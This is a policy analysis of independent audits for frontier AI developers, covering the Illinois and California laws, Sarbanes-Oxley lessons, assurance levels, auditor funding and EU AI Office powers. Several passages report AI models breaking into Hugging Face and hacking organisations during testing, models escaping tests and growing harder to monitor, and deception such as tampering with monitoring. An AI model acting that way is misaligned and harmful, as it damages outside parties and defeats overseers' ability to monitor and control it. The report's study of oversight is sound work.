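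The Illinois law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor's report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and the law does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract or the free tokens METR receives might not. Unlike European platform law, the Illinois law does not restrict what other services an auditor may sell to the developer or how long it may keep the same client.

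Illinois could have broken the link between developer and auditor by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Under the same Illinois law, the state will charge large developers a compulsory fee, shared among them, to cover its administrative costs, and a similar fee could have financed the fund for auditors.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. No public body licenses auditors or approves a developer's choice. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is little agreement yet on what these are for frontier AI.

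**Access.** Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The audit provisions do not mention staff interviews or model tests, which an auditor might need to check whether a safeguard works. An auditor could argue that these are also reasonably necessary, but European auditors have an explicit right of access to staff and computer systems.

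Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each cut as far as it safely can.

The Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for access to the audit report, but the text adopted by the Illinois General Assembly allows redactions in their copy as well as the public one. This is a serious weakness, because officials who see only what the public sees cannot judge whether a redaction hides a violation. By contrast, the 2019 Facebook order gave the FTC a right to the assessor's working papers. If Illinois officials do obtain an unredacted report, the law exempts it from freedom of information requests, so a developer could give them a full copy without making it public.

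The auditor reports only to the developer, which passes the report on to the state. Employees who assess serious risks can take their concerns directly to officials, and the law protects them from retaliation. The law does not extend this protection to outside auditors, and it allows the developer to bind them to confidentiality.

A developer that skips the audit, makes misleading statements about its risks or breaks its own safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Even for a company with revenue just above $500 million, the first fine would be at most about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent, which would be about $30 million for the same company. The law does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, and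 the state cannot stop a model because of a bad audit.

### An audit of promises

Illinois law calls for an audit of a developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section"; the auditor does not decide whether a model is safe. The main requirement is that the developer write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document describes, among other things, how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what results it treats as dangerous and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

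Each developer chooses the thresholds in its framework. Suppose two developers test how much their models help novices to produce a dangerous virus. The first developer's framework permits release if the novices' success rate rises by less than 30 percentage points, and the second's sets the limit at 10. Both developers release models that raise the rate by 20 points. Only the second developer has violated its framework and could face a fine, although its model is no more dangerous.

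A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. In PwC's assessments of Facebook and EY's audits under the Digital Services Act, the company likewise supplied much of the standard. Illinois offers some protection because frameworks are public, so critics could notice a lax threshold, and a developer must justify any material change within 30 days. But the framework need only describe the company's "approach" to outside standards, and the law does not require the auditor to reject a threshold for being too lax.

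Checking whether developers keep their promises is still useful. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from making companies document their safety processes to making them demonstrate that the processes work as intended. An incident at OpenAI suggests why this matters. According to a New York Times report cited by Duball, staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and executives called for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. If OpenAI's framework had promised those checks, an auditor could have used the test records to find that the checks were missing, without having to determine how safe the model was.

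Auditors may go further because the section they audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they can't test such a statement without looking at the evidence behind it. METR did something similar in November 2026 when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. An ambitious auditor in Illinois could make a similar comparison. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a cautious auditor could accept almost any defensible wording.

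### Why California and New York have no audit duty

The three state laws use the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sees a common regulatory model emerging from them. The main differences appear in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026):

| | California | New York | Illinois |
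|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Developers in California and New York must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but each company can decide how much outside assessment to use.

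California twice considered requiring audits of frontier developers. SB 1047 would have required them yearly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed audits. An early draft of the law that California passed in 2025 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

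The practical objections to an audit duty are cost, immature standards and a shortage of auditors. The shortage is the hardest to answer. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. If ten frontier developers each needed a team as large as PwC's first one at Facebook, the audits would occupy 130 people, a large share of the world's few hundred full-time specialists. Ordinary auditors can do much of the paperwork in a compliance audit, but the team also needs someone who understands the tests.

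Supporters of an audit requirement can reply that the shortage of auditors will last as long as nobody has to buy audits. Guaranteed yearly demand gives audit firms a reason to train staff, and Illinois has given them until 2028. This is a good argument for a delayed start, which the early California draft also had. It is less convincing as a prediction that the audits will be good, because New York City's hiring law created steady demand for bias audits and many of them were poor.

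Immature standards are a stronger objection to auditing safety than to auditing compliance. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Deciding whether those tests rule out a catastrophe is much harder, and two competent auditors might disagree. This helps explain why a legislature might require only a compliance audit, but the Illinois audit therefore does not assess whether the tests rule out a catastrophe, which is the question the public cares about most.

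SB 315 covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the cost of an audit matters least. Desai's warning that expensive assurance could exclude smaller firms applies more to schemes without such a threshold. Audits also take up safety staff's time, and the work would multiply if three states each had different audit rules.

### Proposals for a federal law

The Illinois agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state law, provided it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The White House accord would almost certainly not qualify, because it is voluntary and sets no rules for auditors. A federal executive order of June 2026, which Latham & Watkins also describe, created a review process for new frontier models, but that process is voluntary too.

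Duball reported in September that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Democrats have since won control of Congress, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

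The court test would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would be very hard to meet because the developer holds most of the evidence about a new model and few dangers look imminent before release. Without licensing, the government could not exclude an incompetent evaluator before the work began. Illinois cannot do so either, and its attorney general has no power to block a model.

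*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes stronger powers. Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Power over training would let the government act earlier than power over release, which matters because developers use new models internally before selling them.

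David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Large developers can pay for evaluators and withstand delays that might put a new competitor out of business, so rules they propose could protect their lead.

A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would answer much of this objection, because it would exempt start-ups. Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, which does more of the risky training that could be blocked than any newcomer does. But companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Pritzker made that accusation when he signed SB 315, telling reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of rules, according to Capitol News Illinois. Anthropic's leaked draft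 is more open to this charge than Amodei's plan, because the draft would have made it difficult to block a model.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The final wording could decide whether the Illinois audits happen. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it includes equivalent audits, but Congress can override a state law without meeting the state's conditions. It could do so before the first audit duty begins in January 2028.

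## Financial auditing after Enron and proposals to copy its reforms for AI

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which overhauled the rules for auditors of American public companies. The energy company Enron had collapsed a few months earlier, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts and inflated profits. Several proposals for AI auditing copy parts of the act.

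### Andersen's fees from Enron

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it upset Enron's managers. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it.

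Andersen's staff had the skill to find some of the faults in Enron's accounts, but the firm was not independent enough to insist on correcting them. In 1997 the staff proposed corrections of $51 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway on the ground that the sum was immaterial, although Enron's reported profit that year was only $105 million. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

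Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice the following June, after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies.

Nobody can show that the consulting fees in particular distorted Andersen's judgment. Even without them, the $25 million audit fee gave Andersen a strong reason to please Enron, and Congress left that incentive in place.

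### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The law bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company it audits. These include bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial software, all of which could leave the firm checking its own work. The firm can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves, and it can sell consulting to companies it does not audit.

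The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the account after five years, which limits personal loyalty to the client. The firm can stay indefinitely, so the next partner takes over a client that the firm still wants to keep.

Under a cooling-off rule, a firm generally cannot audit a company for a year after a member of its audit team becomes that company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior finance officer. Without the rule, an auditor might be lenient with a company in the hope of a job there.

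Company managers also lost the power to choose the auditor. An audit committee of independent directors now appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.

Finally, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund this work.

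Those fees pay for the supervision of auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors, so an audit firm that loses a client loses that income.

### Whether audits improved

There is reasonable evidence that inspection improves audits. Some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. His 2016 study found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Other differences between countries may explain part of the result, since the study was not randomised.

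The PCAOB's figures are harder to interpret. The most serious of its common findings is that an auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. This does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the failure rate in their sample does not represent the rate for all audits.

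Among the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), failure rates drifted down in the 2010s and rose sharply in the early 2020s, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. They have since fallen again:

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other firms did much worse. Flook (2026) reports rates of 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton in 2025. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 39 per cent in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

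George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for twelve years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the latest figures suggest. Kramer calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the earlier trend would have produced a deficiency rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in one year, which is very unlikely to be chance. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's fall in rates, but it had offered no similar explanation this time.

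The PCAOB has also come under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, first before the board and then before the SEC. The board approved the reports on Deloitte and KPMG in May 2026 but the one on EY only in late July. Kramer thinks the delay may mean that somebody removed findings. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether the two officials recused themselves.

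Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors did not go easy on every firm, but we would also expect those rates if only the most influential firms had won concessions. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, regards the lower rates as meaningful progress but cautions that inspections do not measure a firm's overall quality. Outsiders can't tell whether firms won concessions, because the law keeps the draft reports secret.

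### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for bringing this system to AI is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four "AI Assurance Levels". The level is the auditor's confidence in the report's conclusion, so a report could have a high level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

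| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; false statements by the company |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems |
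| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company did no secret training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1 the auditor mostly relies on the company's statements for anything it cannot test from outside. At level 2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, including from internal documents, staff interviews and reruns of some of the company's tests. It also checks that the model it examined is the one the company has deployed. At level 3 it can investigate anything that concerns it. Level 4 would add surprise inspections of data centres and several audit teams that share no tools or staff. The plan compares this level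 to checks on compliance with arms-control treaties.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can give readers the wrong idea of the company's risks. For example, a developer might have its best-behaved public chatbot audited while its staff use a version with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon. METR's team at Anthropic has two features of level 3, continuing access and funding from donors, but level 3 would also require an oversight body to receive its unredacted reports, and none does.

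The scheme would make audit washing harder, because a company could not present three weeks of outside testing as a full inspection. But a level describes only how thorough the auditor was, and even a level 4 audit would not make up for weak criteria.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* also proposes testing evaluators' performance, as forensic laboratories do, ideally by adding test cases to their normal work without telling them. In AI, the test case could be a model with a planted fault. Neither the criteria for such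 a scheme nor a body to run it exists yet.

A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors. It would write standards for governments to approve, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and it could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. It could inspect an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests choosing some audits at random, plus high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints, and making auditors redo unsupported work at their own expense.

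A regulator modeled on the PCAOB could fall under the control of a single government, since one administration was recently able to replace nearly the whole PCAOB board. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting several governments appoint and remove board members and by funding the body from several sources. They would also give many seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. A body that answers to several governments would be harder for any one of them to capture, but probably also slower to agree on standards.

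Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their ties to developers, including money, shares and advisory roles, and suggest listing these ties in a public register. They would also restrict staff moves between developers and audit firms in both directions, whereas the cooling-off rule in Sarbanes-Oxley covers only auditors who join a client. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

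### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio, AVERI and three other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues sort them into four groups:

- **Access.** Evaluators can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
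- **Resources.** They have enough computing power and time to explore and repeat their tests.
- **Autonomy.** They decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** They disclose their methods, the limits on their access and publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

Payment may not depend on the results. Anyone who directly holds shares in the company, or has a close relative who does, may not take part in the evaluation. This is stricter than the plan by Brundage and colleagues, which bars only lead auditors from holding shares.

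AEF-1 gives readers a checklist for judging a published evaluation, and an evaluator can point to it when a developer offers worse terms. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer can refuse access altogether without breaking any rule. Adan and colleagues add that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to carry out an evaluation. It also applies to one evaluation at a time, so it does not show whether the evaluator could afford to repeat the work on the next model.

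### Who should pay

Changing who pays the auditor changes whom the auditor wants to please, but every arrangement leaves some pressure behind.

| Who pays | Whom the auditor would want to please | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Whoever at the company chooses the auditor | The company switches to a more lenient firm |
| The industry, through a common levy | The companies that contribute most | They cut the money or steer it towards comfortable topics |
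| A regulator's pool | The officials who assign the work | Officials choose the cheapest firm or bend to political pressure |
| An insurer | The insurer's risk managers | Nobody examines harms that the policy excludes |
| Customers | The largest buyers | Each customer waits for another to pay |

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of what can go wrong when the audited party pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give the top rating. Many securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, then lost much of their value when house prices fell.

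Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a voluntary version of the industry levy, in which developers would pay into a shared assessment fund that their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. No company would pay its own auditor, but the industry would still control the funding, and its members might all prefer lenient audits. A trust could reduce that control. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts, but the board still relies on Meta for later payments.

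A regulator's pool would make the charge compulsory. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a version in which an administrator independent of the companies and the auditors would collect fees, choose an auditor for each company and pay the auditor as it completed agreed stages of the work. Auditors would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. A company could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or inadequate qualifications but could not choose the replacement. Auditors would earn no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus could encourage false alarms. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat audits, which the original auditor could not block.

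Brundage and colleagues see promise in insurers, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims. This incentive works best for common, measurable harms, such as a chatbot giving a business's customers wrong information. An insurer has little reason to study a catastrophe that would cost more than it could pay. Some insurers are already moving to exclude AI from their policies.

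Customers want to know whether a product works, but a report that one customer buys is useful to all the others. Credit rating agencies, for example, originally sold their ratings to investors and began charging issuers around 1970, possibly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the ratings. A customer that has already built its business around a model may also prefer not to hear bad news about it.

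Under all of these arrangements, auditors still depend on the developer for things only the developer can supply. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI when it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The credits paid for the use of a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A pool could pay for such credits but could not secure access to an unreleased model.

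The case for the regulator's pool is the strongest, because it takes both the payment and the choice of auditor away from the company. The trial in Gujarat supports making both changes together, although it also included rechecks of the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues thought the evidence was too thin to recommend any model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The laws Illinois and California passed in 2026 both let developers pay their own auditors.

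### Licensed private verifiers

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state-approved category of AI auditors called independent verification organisations (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for the verifiers' expertise, methods and independence, and procedures for suspending those that mislead the agency or have serious conflicts of interest. The agency's working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

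No developer has to hire a verifier, but one that does can pay it "at reasonable market rates", provided the payment does not depend on the result. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have set up a dedicated commission and two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called the final version a "landmark law" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office.

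Critics say private verifiers will compete to be lenient, because developers will shop around for approval as banks did with credit rating agencies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* supports licensed verifiers but objects to letting companies choose and pay them. It also proposes barring verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess, just as Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit. SB 813 directs the agency to consider conflicts of interest but does not ban such sales.

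Defenders can answer that competition also encourages better and cheaper tests, and that a verifier caught cheating would lose its reputation and its licence. But Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms in the world, and fear for its reputation did not restrain it. The threat of losing a licence would be more convincing if the state had to check verifiers' work. SB 813 requires each verifier to send an annual summary of its methods, but it does not require the agency to inspect any audits. The state might therefore learn about a lenient verifier only after a complaint or an accident.

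Proposals in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need some protection, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems, but they would protect only auditors who follow good practice. The draft's exception is so narrow that it could also shield careless auditors.

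The federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that this leaves out more common harms, which depend on how people use a model. A model may be harmless when drafting emails but need an independent check when screening job applicants.

### How far the comparison with accounting holds

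Accountants follow rules developed over many decades and measure errors in money. Anyone can compare Enron's $51 million of uncorrected errors with its $105 million profit and argue about whether the errors mattered. AI auditors have no such unit, and there is no agreement on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new audit. Financial accounts also cover a finished year, whereas leading AI developers release new models about every two months. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit finding state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change.

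Inspection of AI auditors could begin before anyone settles these questions. The PCAOB's inspectors mainly ask whether an auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, and inspectors of AI auditors could ask the same. If an auditor concluded that a model cannot help with cyberattacks after testing it with half its tools switched off, an inspector could reject that conclusion without deciding how much help would be acceptable.

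Giving the choice of auditor to independent directors may do less good in AI than in finance. Directors are supposed to protect shareholders, who lose money when a company's accounts are false, but the victims of an AI accident may have no connection with the company. A director could sincerely believe that a strict auditor would harm shareholders by delaying a profitable model.

The ban on side services would be easy to copy for AI, and it would probably rule out an evaluator with a business like Accenture's. Rotation and cooling-off periods would be harder to copy because there are so few specialists. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating embedded evaluators to keep them from growing too close to a developer, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. Many experts have worked for a developer or hold shares in one, and former employees of a private company often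 cannot sell their shares quickly.

Financial rules also do not address shared beliefs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often think alike about the dangers of AI, so they may overlook the same things. The two groups can also be connected through funding. Brundage's own institute, AVERI, has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. To find auditors with fewer ties to AI companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers.

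Although accounting has many practitioners, the Big Four firms audit the companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the American stock market. There were five before Andersen collapsed, and if a regulator destroyed another, large companies would have very little choice of auditor. A supervisor of AI auditors would have this problem from the start, because withdrawing accreditation from METR alone could remove about a tenth of the world's full-time specialists.

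## Public inspectors: the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

A government can inspect AI developers itself or, as California plans to do, license private verifiers. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, can legally demand developers' documents and access to their models, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The UK AI Security Institute has no such power and can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. But it has more technical specialists than the AI Office's safety unit, and it has been testing frontier models since 2023.

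### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most advanced models may pose "systemic risks", such as helping with biological attacks or escaping human control. Their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

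Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The office can demand information, including technical documentation and reports on a model.
2. It can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to give them access.
3. It can order the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding instead.

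The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model only to determine whether the developer complied with the AI Act, if the developer's documents leave that unclear, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds documents or refuses access, so hiding evidence does not lower the maximum fine a developer faces. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

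Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so it cannot see which tests the inspectors run. METR's team at Anthropic has similarly deep access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

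In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a violation and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health. American proposals to let officials block models have not become law.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on such ties would exclude METR and Apollo Research, which both have agreements with OpenAI. A developer can object to the Commission's choice but cannot choose the expert itself.

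### What changed in August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not delay or weaken the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

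According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendments expanded the office's role to include supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The office can carry out on-site inspections for this work. The Commission must give it adequate staff and money, but the summary gives no figure.

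Before the powers took effect, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, mostly people with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These counts may overlap, so adding them together could count some staff twice. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

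### How the office has used its powers

The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may turn to formal powers when these fall short (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. In the other, it asked selected developers of the most advanced models how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing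 a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission did not name the recipients.

The requests came soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing.

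By November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The incidents exposed a possible gap in the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether it covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this includes an escape during testing. The Commission could reply that the exemption should not cover harm to outsiders, or that the model was already on the market. If the developer is right, the office has the least power over the internal models that METR and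 other embedded evaluators most want to examine.

In November, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to independently check developers' statements about computing power and test results. The office had been quick to request information, but there was no public sign that it had used its new powers to evaluate a model, withdraw one or fine a developer.

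### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models but does not require an outside evaluator. The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. Christoph notes that companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

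Developers that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model that poses a systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the code's process. It can also do so if it looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

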